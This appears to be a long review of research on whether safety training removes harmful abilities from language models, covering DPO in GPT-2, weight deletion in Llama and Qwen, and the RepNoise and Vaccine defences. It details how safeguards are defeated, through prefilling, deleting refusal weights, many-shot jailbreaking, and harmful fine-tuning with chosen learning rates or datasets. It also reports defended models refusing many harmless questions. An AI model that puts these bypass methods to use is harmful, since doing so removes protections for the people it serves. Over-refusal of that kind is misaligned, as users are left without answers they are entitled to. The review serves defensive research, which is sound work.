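Lee, Bai and colleagues (not the group behind the freezing experiments) studied preference training in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The preferred texts were ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and the others were toxic.

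Each MLP in the model adds up fixed vectors $v_i$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where $x$ is the hidden state and $\sigma$ maps negative numbers to values near zero. The vector $v_i$ therefore contributes much only when $x$ points along its key, $k_i$. Some of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

DPO lowered the average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors and their keys hardly changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers moved the hidden states away from the toxic keys. Lee, Bai and colleagues then multiplied just seven of the keys by ten, and toxicity went back up to 0.458 with no loss of fluency. In the formula above, which leaves out bias terms, multiplying a key by ten can't turn a negative product positive, so the scaling presumably amplified activation that DPO had reduced but not removed.

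Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning added a wrapper in a few neurons, while in GPT-2 the change was spread over many layers. The GPT-2 paper suggests that DPO's penalty for straying from the original model might explain this. In both cases, though, the old ability remained in the model. Counting letters and swearing are very different from giving instructions for a crime, and neither experiment involved a model that refuses.

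The third paper, by Wei and colleagues in 2024, did study refusal. It found that safety alignment depends on less than 3% of a model's weights, according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 paper reuses the 2024 method, which deletes the weights that matter most for writing refusals. After this edit, and without any other attack, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.69 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting weights can't add abilities to a model, so it must already have been able to write the harmful answers.

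### Finding the weights that harmful answers depend on

Conversely, in an April 2026 study, Orgad and colleagues asked whether they could delete a model's ability to write harmful answers while leaving its recognition of harm in place. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

They first removed each model's refusals and collected its answers to harmful requests from AdvBench. For each weight $W$, they then computed the score

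$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request}),$$

averaged over 412 requests. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(W)$. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2. Its score is −0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers wanted the weights with the most negative scores.

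Many of these weights also matter for writing text of any kind. Orgad and colleagues therefore scored the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and kept those that mattered most for them. This left between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights to delete, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

The choice of weights mattered, because deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights, matched for magnitude and position in the model, changed almost nothing. The method doesn't isolate every ability, however. When the researchers used it to delete factual knowledge, harmful answers declined at roughly the same rate as the knowledge.

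### What the deletion removed

The next table gives results for two of the models on AdvBench requests. For the harmfulness scores, the researchers wrote the opening words of a compliant answer and let the model continue (prefilling).

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests it calls harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
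| Harmless requests it calls harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of its explanations of harm (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

These conditions are favourable, because the researchers had also used AdvBench to choose the weights. A harder test used requests from a different dataset and combined prefilling with deleting refusal weights. In that test, Llama's harmfulness score fell only by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. Qwen2.5-14B ended at 0.13, and Qwen2.5-32B was still at 0.46.

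Llama also did poorly against many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented conversations in which the assistant complies. With 16 such conversations, the edited model scored 0.245 and the original 0.218. With 256, the edited model was clearly safer, scoring 0.239 against the original's 0.425. Both edited Qwen models stayed below 0.05 throughout.

When the edited models could no longer refuse, they often wrote gibberish instead of a harmful answer, sometimes repeating a single letter. They had apparently lost the ability to turn stored knowledge into a usable answer. Deleting weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even after the researchers removed examples that belonged to both categories. Malware and hate speech have few facts in common, so the deleted weights probably don't store the facts themselves.

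The models kept their general abilities fairly well, with the largest losses in following instructions. But standard benchmarks miss some of the damage. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance, which is close to topics that models learn to refuse, rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models usually answered these questions, often after apologising.

### What happened to recognition

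Orgad and colleagues tested recognition by asking the models whether a request was harmful and why. They didn't probe hidden states, so their results don't establish whether a frozen probe would still work.

By this test, the models kept most of their ability to recognise harm, but the paper's phrase "largely preserved" is too strong for Llama, which called almost a third of harmless requests harmful after the deletion. The edited models also refused nearly every request that mentioned harm, including requests to explain it. Llama's refusal rate for such explanations rose from 50% to 100%, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 1% to 99%. The researchers obtained the explanations in the table only by writing the opening words themselves. A developer would have to do something similar to use these models as content moderators.

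Recognition may have survived because it depends on general understanding of language. The researchers also tried to delete harm detection from Llama, but couldn't without ruining its trivia answers and fluency. This agrees with the earlier probe results on base models.

The ability to write harmful answers was also harder to locate than refusal. Deleting refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as deleting them in every layer. For harmful answers, no quarter of the layers was enough in any of the three models, and half was enough only in Llama. A defender who wants to remove this ability probably has to change most of the model.

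### Safety training changes where the ability sits

Orgad and colleagues' comparison of models suggests that safety training changes how a model's weights support harmful abilities, though the early papers can give the impression that it leaves those abilities unchanged. Allowing a loss of up to five percentage points in trivia accuracy, the team could reduce harmful answers to prefilled requests by 92% in the safety-trained Llama, but by only 48% in its base version. In the base model, harmful answers seem to depend on the same weights as everything else.

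The developers of the OLMo-3-7B models published a version from each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. After supervised fine-tuning, with refusal disabled, deleting weights reduced harmful answers by 38.5%, with a loss of up to ten points in trivia accuracy. After the next stage, DPO, the reduction in harmful answers was 94.1%. Safety training may therefore concentrate the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer weights without removing it. Orgad and colleagues caution that they would need a controlled experiment to identify what in the training causes this.

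### What thirty harmful examples brought back

Orgad and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on 30 harmful examples. The paper's main text says this largely restored harmful generation, while the appendix calls the recovery partial. The difference depends on how one grades the answers. StrongREJECT, the automatic grader used for the harmfulness scores, often rated answers from the edited and original models almost equally. The researchers therefore had another language model rate each answer's usefulness to a malicious user from 1 to 10.

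With prefilling, the fine-tuned original models had a median usefulness of 9. The edited models scored lower because some of their answers looked like harmful answers but had little content. For example, when asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the original Llama model described the tool's features in detail, while the edited one gave the tool's name and a sentence on its purpose. StrongREJECT scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81 respectively.

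Thirty examples can't contain the facts needed for all five kinds of harm in the test, so most of the recovered content was probably already in the edited models. The experiment would be stronger with a control like the plot-twist study's, a model never trained on the material. It also gives little evidence about a determined attacker, who can use hundreds of examples. The researchers present the deletion as a way to learn about models, not as a deployable defence.

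The deletion held up better when the fine-tuning data was harmless. After training on an ordinary instruction dataset, the edited Llama model scored 0.036 for harmfulness, compared with 0.300 for the original. The benefit was smaller for Qwen2.5-32B, where the edited model scored 0.153 and the original 0.224.

### Four combinations of recognising and producing

The study happens to contain an example of every combination. The percentages show how often each model called harmful and harmless requests harmful.

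| Recognises harm? | Produces harm? | Model | Harmful / harmless requests called harmful | Harmfulness of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Original Llama-3.1-8B, with prefilling | 99% / 2% | 0.55 |
| Yes | No | Qwen2.5-14B without its harmful-answer weights, with prefilling | 90% / 8% | 0.00 |
| No | Yes | Qwen2.5-14B without its refusal weights | 18% / 12% | 0.64 |
| No | No | Llama-3.1-8B without the weights for explaining harm | 17% / 12% | 0.03 |

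The two Qwen models are the most informative pair because they started as the same model. One lost most of its ability to write harmful answers but could still judge whether requests were harmful, while the other wrote harmful answers and judged requests barely better than chance. The second model also gave strange explanations, such as objecting to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" was ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates. Nobody probed its hidden states, so they may still have separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

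The last row is a weak example because that Llama model's answers about harmful topics were mostly incoherent, although it did almost as well on trivia as before.

Recognising harm does not by itself stop a model from producing it. The original Llama model called 99% of harmful requests harmful, yet it wrote harmful answers after a few words of prefilled text. Further training can produce the same combination more permanently, as it did in Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-learning models. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss depends only on the probability of the target answers, so it does not directly favour erasing or preserving the harmfulness representation. A provider could use a probe to trigger an alarm, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the probe.

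The Qwen model that recognised harm but couldn't produce it is closer to what a defender would want. It shows that this combination is possible, at least until someone trains the model further. A defence against harmful fine-tuning also has to make the lost ability hard to relearn, and deleting a few weights doesn't do this if the underlying knowledge remains. Rosati and colleagues try to remove that knowledge by pushing the model's hidden states for harmful text towards random noise. Perturbation-aware alignment leaves the ability in place and trains the model to keep refusing when fine-tuning shifts its hidden states.

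Completely removing a model's ability to produce harmful answers would probably make its harmless answers worse, because they draw on much of the same knowledge. A model that knows nothing about how malware works can't help anyone defend against it, and may be worse at explaining the danger.

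## Representation noising: removing the information an attacker would reuse

After Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights that harmful answers depend on, training on thirty harmful examples restored much of the lost content. Rosati and colleagues designed representation noising (RepNoise) to make this kind of relearning harder. The developer pushes the model's hidden states for harmful text towards noise once, before releasing the weights, hoping to leave little information that an attacker could reuse when fine-tuning the model.

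### Four conditions for a defended model

The researchers judge a defence by four conditions they proposed in an earlier paper. In their setting, an attacker trains the model on harmful data for $t$ steps and succeeds once a harmfulness score $g$ passes a threshold $\phi$ that the defender chooses.

- **Resistance:** the attacker should need as many training steps as possible before $g > \phi$.
- **Stability:** before any attack, the defended model should do about as well on harmless tasks as the original.
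- **Generalisation:** the defence should also work against harmful examples that the defender didn't have.
- **Trainability:** other people should still be able to fine-tune the model on harmless data, to about the same performance and in about the same number of steps.

A defended model should remain trainable on harmless data. Otherwise, a developer could resist attacks by publishing a model that nobody can train at all. This requirement is in tension with resistance to attacks, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning use the same algorithm and differ only in the data.

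A defence is good enough if the attacker can't afford the training steps needed to overcome it, but those steps are currently very cheap. Rosati and colleagues put the cost of their main large attack at no more than 1.40 Canadian dollars of rented computing, and the cost of running RepNoise at about 2.80. A defence that made the attack a hundred times longer would raise its cost to at most 140 dollars.

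### Mutual information, and why a high loss isn't enough

RepNoise aims to reduce the mutual information between harmful text and the hidden states that represent it. For a text $X$ and its hidden states $Z$, this is

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the text, in bits, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the hidden states. Suppose the text is one of eight equally likely harmful answers, so that $H(X)$ is 3 bits. If each answer has its own hidden state, knowing the state settles which answer it is, and the mutual information is 3 bits. If the state reveals only whether the answer is among the first four or the last four, 2 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the state is noise that has nothing to do with the answer, the mutual information is zero.

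Gradient ascent trains a model not to write harmful answers by raising its loss on them. This makes the harmful words unlikely, but the model can achieve it by changing only its last few layers. Let $z$ be a hidden state that identifies the answer and $W$ the layers that turn it into words, so that the output is $Wz$. Gradient ascent can change $W$ so that it scrambles the output, while $z$ stays as informative as before. The attacker then only has to relearn $W$. If $z$ were pure noise, no choice of $W$ could recover the answer from it.

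The data processing inequality expresses the same idea. If the model's output $Y$ depends on the text only through $Z$, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z).$$

The output can't contain more information about the text than the hidden states do. Rosati and colleagues therefore try to reduce $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information between the text and the hidden states, at every layer, as well as raising the loss.

### The loss, term by term

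Each training pair contains a harmful answer and a safe answer to the same question. The harmful answers come from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers that human annotators labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers had Llama 2 write the safe answers, which include refusals. The main version used 10,000 pairs, once each.

At each training step, RepNoise does the following.

1. It computes the ordinary training loss on the safe answers. Keeping this low preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text.
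2. It runs the harmful answers through the model and records the hidden activations at every layer.
3. It applies the model's output layer to the activations of each layer in turn, as if that layer were the last, and measures how well they predict the harmful answer. Training pushes this loss up.
4. It measures how far the activations at each layer are from a sample of Gaussian noise. Training pushes this distance down.

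With $n$ layers, the complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{safe}} + w_{\text{noise}}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} \text{MMD}_l - w_{\text{ascent}}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\ell_{\text{harmful}}^{\,l}\right).$$

The logarithm is there because the harmful loss can grow large enough to outweigh the other terms. If it rises from 2 to 20, its logarithm rises only from 0.7 to 3.0.

MMD is maximum mean discrepancy, a way of comparing two sets of samples. It uses a similarity $k(a,b)$ that is 1 when two vectors are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. In its squared form,

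$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,u)],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are activations from harmful text and $u$ and $u'$ are samples of noise. If the two sets have the same distribution, activations resemble noise as much as they resemble each other, and the result is zero.

RepNoise takes the activations from the output of each layer's MLP, before the model adds them to the running hidden state. After the addition, the hidden state is mostly a copy of the previous layer's, and the researchers found that noising it worked less well.

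RepNoise masks the question out of both the noise term and the harmful-loss term, because the model should still understand a harmful question well enough to refuse it. The safe and harmful examples in each pair also share the same question, so without the mask the safe and harmful terms would push the question's hidden states in opposite directions. RepNoise therefore acts on the representations of harmful answers and is meant to leave the representation of the request's harmfulness unchanged.

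Rosati and colleagues give one of the method's two weights as 1 and the other, $\beta$, as 0.001. In their main formula, $\beta$ is the weight on raising the harmful loss, but in their pseudocode it is the weight on the noise, so anyone reproducing the method has to check the code.

The other detail is that a low noise loss doesn't prove that the information has gone. In theory, the hidden states for any *one* harmful text should be distributed like noise, because otherwise they reveal something about which text it was. The noise term instead uses MMD to compare a batch of activations from several texts with a batch of noise. Suppose the eight answers from the earlier example land on eight fixed points that happen to be scattered like a Gaussian sample. MMD would be close to zero, yet each point would still identify its answer, and the mutual information would still be 3 bits.

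### What the theorem claims

Rosati and colleagues support the method with a theorem about how likely training is to get from one set of weights to another. They start from a formula by Achille and colleagues (2019) and simplify it to

$$p \approx e^{-[\mathcal{L}(\theta^*) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_0)]}\int_{\theta_0}^{\theta^*} e^{-\int_0^{t^*} \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\,dt}\,d\theta.$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the weights that the defender releases, $\theta^*$ are weights that do well on the harmful data, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on that data. The first factor depends on the difference in loss between $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$. The second, which the researchers call reachability, depends on the gradients along the path between them. According to the theorem, $p$ is smallest when the released weights minimise $I(X;Z)$.

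They derived this formula from the original by removing the randomness of training and setting a term for the divergence of the gradients to zero. They call the second step a strong assumption and acknowledge that the divergence could greatly affect the result.

The proof also has gaps that the paper doesn't discuss. It assumes that raising the loss makes the gradients larger, but the gradient can be almost zero where the loss is large. It also assumes that lowering $I(X;Z)$ always lowers $I(X;Y)$, but the inequality only makes $I(X;Z)$ an upper bound on $I(X;Y)$. If the hidden states hold 10 bits of information about the text and the output holds 2, the output can still hold 2 after the hidden states are cut to 5.

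The first factor also seems to have the wrong sign for the argument. The proof requires this factor to shrink as the initial loss rises, but in the formula as printed it grows. For example, if the loss at the goal is 1 and the released model's loss is 3, the factor is $e^{2}$, or about 7. If gradient ascent raises the released model's loss to 5, the factor becomes $e^{4}$, or about 55.

Even a correct version of the theorem would describe only the released model. Fine-tuning changes how the model computes $Z$ from $X$, and the text still contains everything the attacker wants the model to learn. If the mutual information were zero at release, the attacker would have to rebuild the hidden states, but the theorem gives no minimum number of steps for this.

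Rosati's theorem attributes resistance to large gradients, and later accounts of the mechanism don't agree with it either. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, class RepNoise as harmful-information removal and explain it as an attempt to leave the harmful gradient with no usable signal. They illustrate this family of defences with a nearly flat stretch of the loss, where gradients are small, though they add that this is only one possible mechanism. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, which has the same first author as RepNoise, state that no existing method for resisting training offers theoretical guarantees, so the case for RepNoise rests on experiments.

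### Results on Llama 2

The main experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat. The researchers first tried the hundred-example attack on examples from BeaverTails, with Qi and colleagues' settings, but it raised their harmfulness score only from 0.04 to 0.06. They therefore used 1,000 and 10,000 examples, at three learning rates. They then gave the attacked models 300 new harmful questions, and a small classifier they had trained on BeaverTails scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

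The table gives the average score for each attack, with the learning rate after the number of examples.

| Attack | No defence | More refusal training | Gradient ascent plus a harmless-text term | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 examples, 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 examples, 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 examples, 6×10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
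| 10,000 examples, 6×10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 examples, 8×10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 examples, 8×10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

RepNoise kept the score between 0.08 and 0.13 in all six attacks. Gradient ascent helped only against the weakest attacks, as expected from the argument about the last few layers, and Vaccine did little better in the same comparison. Additional refusal training gave no protection. Grades from a language model, on a scale of 1 to 5, broadly matched the classifier's scores. The attacked model averaged 4.27 without a defence and 1.81 with RepNoise.

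RepNoise also worked when the task was to continue toxic text. After training on 351 toxic examples, the original model scored between 0.40 and 0.74 for toxicity, and the defended model scored between 0.00 and 0.07.

In the main comparison, the defence and the attack used the same harmful examples, which is the best case for the defender. To test generalisation, Rosati and colleagues left five categories of harm out of the defence data and then attacked the model with 1,000 examples from those categories.

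| Withheld category | Score without a defence | Score with RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.49–0.77 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Privacy | 0.51–0.75 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Toxic language | 0.40–0.80 | 0.06–0.12 |
| Violence | 0.52–0.75 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.53–0.81 | 0.00–0.01 |

In another test, they defended with half of the examples and attacked with the other half, and the score stayed at or below 0.12. The method evidently doesn't need to see the attacker's exact examples. But every example in these tests came from BeaverTails, so the questions withheld from the defence were still similar in style to those it used.

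### What the defence costs the model

On standard tests, RepNoise cost the model very little.

| Test | Original | With RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The defended model also became more cautious. It fully answered 71% of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from 88%. Most of the drop came from partial refusals, such as answers with an ethical objection attached, which rose from 4% to 17%. A user who asks an ordinary question containing an alarming word would probably notice the change, though the researchers call the increase in refusals small.

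To test whether the defended model could still learn harmless tasks, the researchers fine-tuned it and the original model on five tasks that convert a description into structured data. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with the correct answer, rose by nearly the same amount in both models. On a video game dataset, it rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in the original model and from 0.20 to 0.83 in the defended one. This is a fairly easy test because the tasks are narrow and have little in common with harmful answers. Tasks closer to the noised material, such as teaching a model to explain malware to security staff, would reveal more about how much the defence impairs harmless learning.

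Harmless training could also weaken the defence. The researchers fine-tuned the model on each of the five tasks separately, then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples. The score stayed below 0.1 in four cases but reached 0.27 after training on CACAPO, a collection of Dutch and English news. An attacker could presumably fine-tune on harmless data first, which Rosati and colleagues list as a possible vulnerability.

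### Low scores from broken models

Rosati and colleagues repeated the main attacks on Llama-2-13b-chat and on four Qwen 1.5 chat models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, after searching for settings again for each model. RepNoise kept every score at or below 0.12, and most were near zero.

Scores that low often mean that the model has stopped producing sensible text. Before the attack, the defended 4-billion-parameter Qwen model declined to explain how to steal corn. After 500 steps, it wrote that "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". The classifier correctly rates this as harmless. At some learning rates between those in the main table, the defended Llama-2-7b also stopped producing sensible text.

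This can still count as a success, because an attacker has no use for a model that produces incoherent text. But it differs from staying fluent and refusing, as the defended 13-billion-parameter Llama did with the same question. A model that breaks when someone trains it on harmful data might also break when a customer's dataset contains some by accident.

RepNoise also lowered the harmfulness score of the base version of Llama-2-7b, which has no refusal training, from 0.58 to 0.08. But an attack with 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate raised the score to 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the undefended base model after the same attack. If RepNoise worked purely by removing information about harmful text, it should protect a base model about as well as a chat model. Its weaker protection of the base model suggests that it depends partly on the refusals already in the chat model, although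 settings chosen for the base model might have worked better.

### Whether the defence has to reach the early layers

Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's success to its removal of information throughout the model. They found that gradient ascent changed the weights mainly in the last layers, while RepNoise changed them more evenly across all layers. They also applied the output layer to the hidden states at each layer, and found that RepNoise had made harmful text less likely at almost every layer, while gradient ascent had done so mostly near the end.

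For a more direct test, they froze some of the layers while applying RepNoise and then attacked the whole model. (Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments did the reverse, restricting the attacker.)

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples, 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 3×10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, 6×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
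| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Freezing layers 0 to 10 removed the protection, and against the weakest attack the model ended up worse than one with no defence. The defence therefore needs to change the early layers, at least with these settings. This fits the earlier finding that constraining some layers leaves an attacker free to use the others.

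It is less clear that removing information from those layers is the reason. Freezing them also leaves the training procedure with fewer ways to satisfy three conflicting terms, so it may have found a poor compromise. Oddly, freezing the last layer alone let the second attack succeed, with a score of 0.67, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which should include that layer, held the score to 0.13. This is most likely because results vary a lot between runs of the defence, and the table shows only one run of each kind.

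### What the probes found

If RepNoise removes information about harm, a classifier trained on the hidden states should do worse. Rosati and colleagues trained linear probes on the average hidden state at each layer to predict whether an answer was harmful. They used 15,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, half of them unsafe. Most of the probes in the earlier sections were applied to requests alone, while these also cover the answer the model would have to write.

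A harmful fine-tuning attack on the undefended model didn't make the probes more accurate, which is consistent with the view that such attacks use information the model already has. RepNoise lowered probe accuracy by a statistically significant margin, but gradient ascent didn't. Attacking the model defended with RepNoise didn't restore the lost accuracy.

These results come from an earlier version of RepNoise with $\beta = 4$. They appear to strongly support the method's explanation, but the main results use a version with $\beta = 0.001$. An appendix repeats the probing for that version.

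| Version | Change in probe accuracy | Score after 10,000 examples at 8×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 4$ | Clear drop (p < 5×10⁻¹²) | 0.65 |
| $\beta = 0.001$ | Drop of 0.003 (p = 0.065) | 0.12 |

The main version of RepNoise withstood the strong attack even though it had removed almost no information about harm that a probe could detect, while the version that measurably removed such information failed. This is the most serious problem for the idea that RepNoise works by removing information. The main version might have destroyed details that the probe doesn't measure, although the probe results can't be used as evidence that it did. A linear probe misses information in more complicated forms, and telling harmful answers from harmless ones requires far less information than writing them.

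An attack on the main version lowered probe accuracy by a further 0.006, and the researchers also suggest that RepNoise may have moved the weights to a favourable position in the loss landscape. In that case, the defence would work by sending the attacker's training in an unhelpful direction. This explanation fits the broken text that some attacked models produced, and would also account for how easily a change of settings defeats the method.

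The last layer's hidden states provide similarly mixed evidence. Rosati and colleagues plotted these states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts along the two directions in which they varied most. After RepNoise, the harmful texts clustered much more tightly but could still be separated from the harmless ones along one of the two directions. RepNoise seems to have reduced the differences between harmful texts more than the difference between harmful and harmless ones, which is roughly what a defender would want.

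RepNoise could still weaken a monitor that relies on the model's hidden states. A monitor that reads answers as the model writes them would use the same states that RepNoise turns into noise. The mask protects the question from the noise term, but the same weights process the question and the answer, so training could alter both. For the main version, a 0.003 loss in accuracy would hardly matter. A stronger version that removed the information might force a developer to choose between making the model hard to retrain and keeping its internal signal of harm readable.

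### Attacks that defeat RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues report many failures of the defence, most of them in the appendices. The simplest came from a stronger attack of the same kind. With 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴, about four times the highest in the main table, the score reached 0.74. At 8×10⁻⁵, a second pass through the data was enough to defeat the defence. Rosati and colleagues say that learning rates above 8×10⁻⁴ ruined the text, but they also mark the defended model's answers as disfluent at 5×10⁻⁴ and at two rates below 8×10⁻⁵. An attacker therefore can't count on a higher learning rate to produce answers that are both harmful and fluent.

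An attacker can also break the defence by switching datasets, and this takes far less data. The researchers defended a model using BeaverTails, then attacked it with 25 passes through 100 examples based on HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful questions. The score rose to 0.74, compared with 0.06 after the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defence lowered the score after the HEx-PHI attack to 0.01. So the method can cover a new kind of question once the defender has examples of it, but an attacker can choose questions the defender didn't anticipate.

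Protection carried over even less between tasks. A model defended against harmful answers and then attacked with toxic text scored 0.63 to 0.68. At the lowest learning rate, it did worse than the undefended model, which scored 0.40.

RepNoise's results against two of Qi and colleagues' attacks are weaker than its developers' summary suggests. The developers conclude that it defends against training a model to be an "absolutely obedient agent" and against ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the obedient-agent attack raised the score to 3.4 with RepNoise and 4.2 without it, so the defence reduced the damage but left much of it. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the defended model was more harmful than the undefended one, scoring 2.13 compared with 1.68.

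### Sensitivity to settings

RepNoise also stops working when the developer changes the defence itself slightly. The next table shows the score after 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 8×10⁻⁵. An undefended model scores 0.73.

| Change to the defence | Score |
|---|---|
| None (main version) | 0.12 |
| Learning rate of 4×10⁻⁵ instead of 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.74 |
| Two passes through the defence data instead of one | 0.78 |
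| $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.001 | 0.38 |
| $\beta$ of 0.0001 | 0.75 |
| 2,500 pairs of examples instead of 10,000 | 0.68 |
| No noise term | 0.71 |
| No harmful-loss term | 0.74 |
| A different random seed (7) | 0.75 |
| A different random seed (17) | 0.77 |

The two rows that each omit one term show that RepNoise needs both the noise term and the harmful-loss term. Without the noise term, the model withstood an attack with 1,000 examples at the lowest learning rate, scoring 0.08, but failed as the attacks became stronger. Without the harmful-loss term, the model did worse than one without any defence, scoring 0.77 after the same weak attack compared with 0.47.

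The effect of the random seed is the most worrying. A seed sets arbitrary details such as the order of the training examples, yet the defence failed against this attack with two of the three seeds the researchers tried. (They write that seed 17 resisted even longer training, which contradicts the 0.77 in their table.) All the main results come from the remaining seed, 42. Rosati and colleagues say that they picked it without optimising, and I have no reason to doubt them, but they tuned the other settings with that seed. They also seem to have compared settings by how well the model withstood this same attack, so 0.12 is probably an optimistic estimate of what another developer would get.

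A developer could train several defended models, attack each one and release the most resistant. This would deal with unlucky random seeds, but it would select a model for its resistance to the developer's own attacks, which is a weak guarantee when an attacker can choose a different learning rate or dataset.

### Tests on newer models

The original experiments, from 2024, used models that are now old. Later tests of RepNoise on newer models measure somewhat different things, so none is a straightforward replication.

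Rosati and colleagues (2026) applied RepNoise and other methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained the model to recover hazardous knowledge of biology. They measured the recovery with WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

| Attacker's learning rate | Training steps | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 510 | 0.47 |
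| 5×10⁻⁶ | 40 | 0.63 |
| 8×10⁻⁶ | 30 | 0.62 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 0.63 |
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 33 | 0.65 |

RepNoise slowed the attack at the lowest learning rate, but at the other four, the attack succeeded in 30 to 40 steps. In the 2024 experiments, the defended Llama 2 had withstood more than a thousand steps at 3×10⁻⁵. The two tests differ in difficulty and content, since choosing the right answer to a biology question is easier than writing harmful instructions, and the defence had to suppress a different kind of material. Even so, the result is evidence against any general claim that RepNoise makes removed knowledge slow to relearn.

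Li and colleagues tested RepNoise on two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B against an attack that plants a backdoor by editing weights directly. RepNoise reduced the attack's success on one classification task and made no difference on another. Since RepNoise resists gradient-based training and this attack uses none, these results are weak evidence of how well it defends against harmful fine-tuning.

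Zloczower and colleagues mention an independent stress test in which changing the seed, training software, schedule or data overturned conclusions from the original evaluation. The original researchers' appendices give reason to expect this. Zloczower and colleagues also tested six defences on newer models, but RepNoise was not one of them.

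## Perturbation-aware alignment: training for shifted representations

Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise so that an attacker would find little to reuse. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) instead assume that fine-tuning will move a model's hidden states, and train the model in advance to keep giving safe answers when it does. They call this perturbation-aware alignment. Their training data pairs harmful requests with safe answers and contains no harmful answers, so the model's representations of harmful text stay largely as they were, and an attacker who gets past Vaccine can use those representations straight away.

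Vaccine is meant for fine-tuning services, where the provider can't know in advance what data customers will upload or how much of it will be harmful. It changes only the alignment stage, the safety training the provider does before any customer fine-tunes the model, so the provider does the extra computation once, not for every customer.

### Embedding drift and alignment loss

Huang and colleagues tracked alignment loss and embedding drift while fine-tuning an aligned Llama-2-7B. Alignment loss is the model's training loss on the safety examples from the alignment stage. It rises as the model forgets its safe answers. Embedding drift is the distance between the aligned and fine-tuned models' hidden states on those same examples, measured at the output of each attention layer.

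With ordinary safety training, drift began to rise at about step 1,000 of fine-tuning, and the alignment loss at about step 1,500. Both also rose as more of the data was harmful. Huang and colleagues conjecture that drift causes the forgetting of safety training, because the shifted hidden states may no longer carry the right information about the input.

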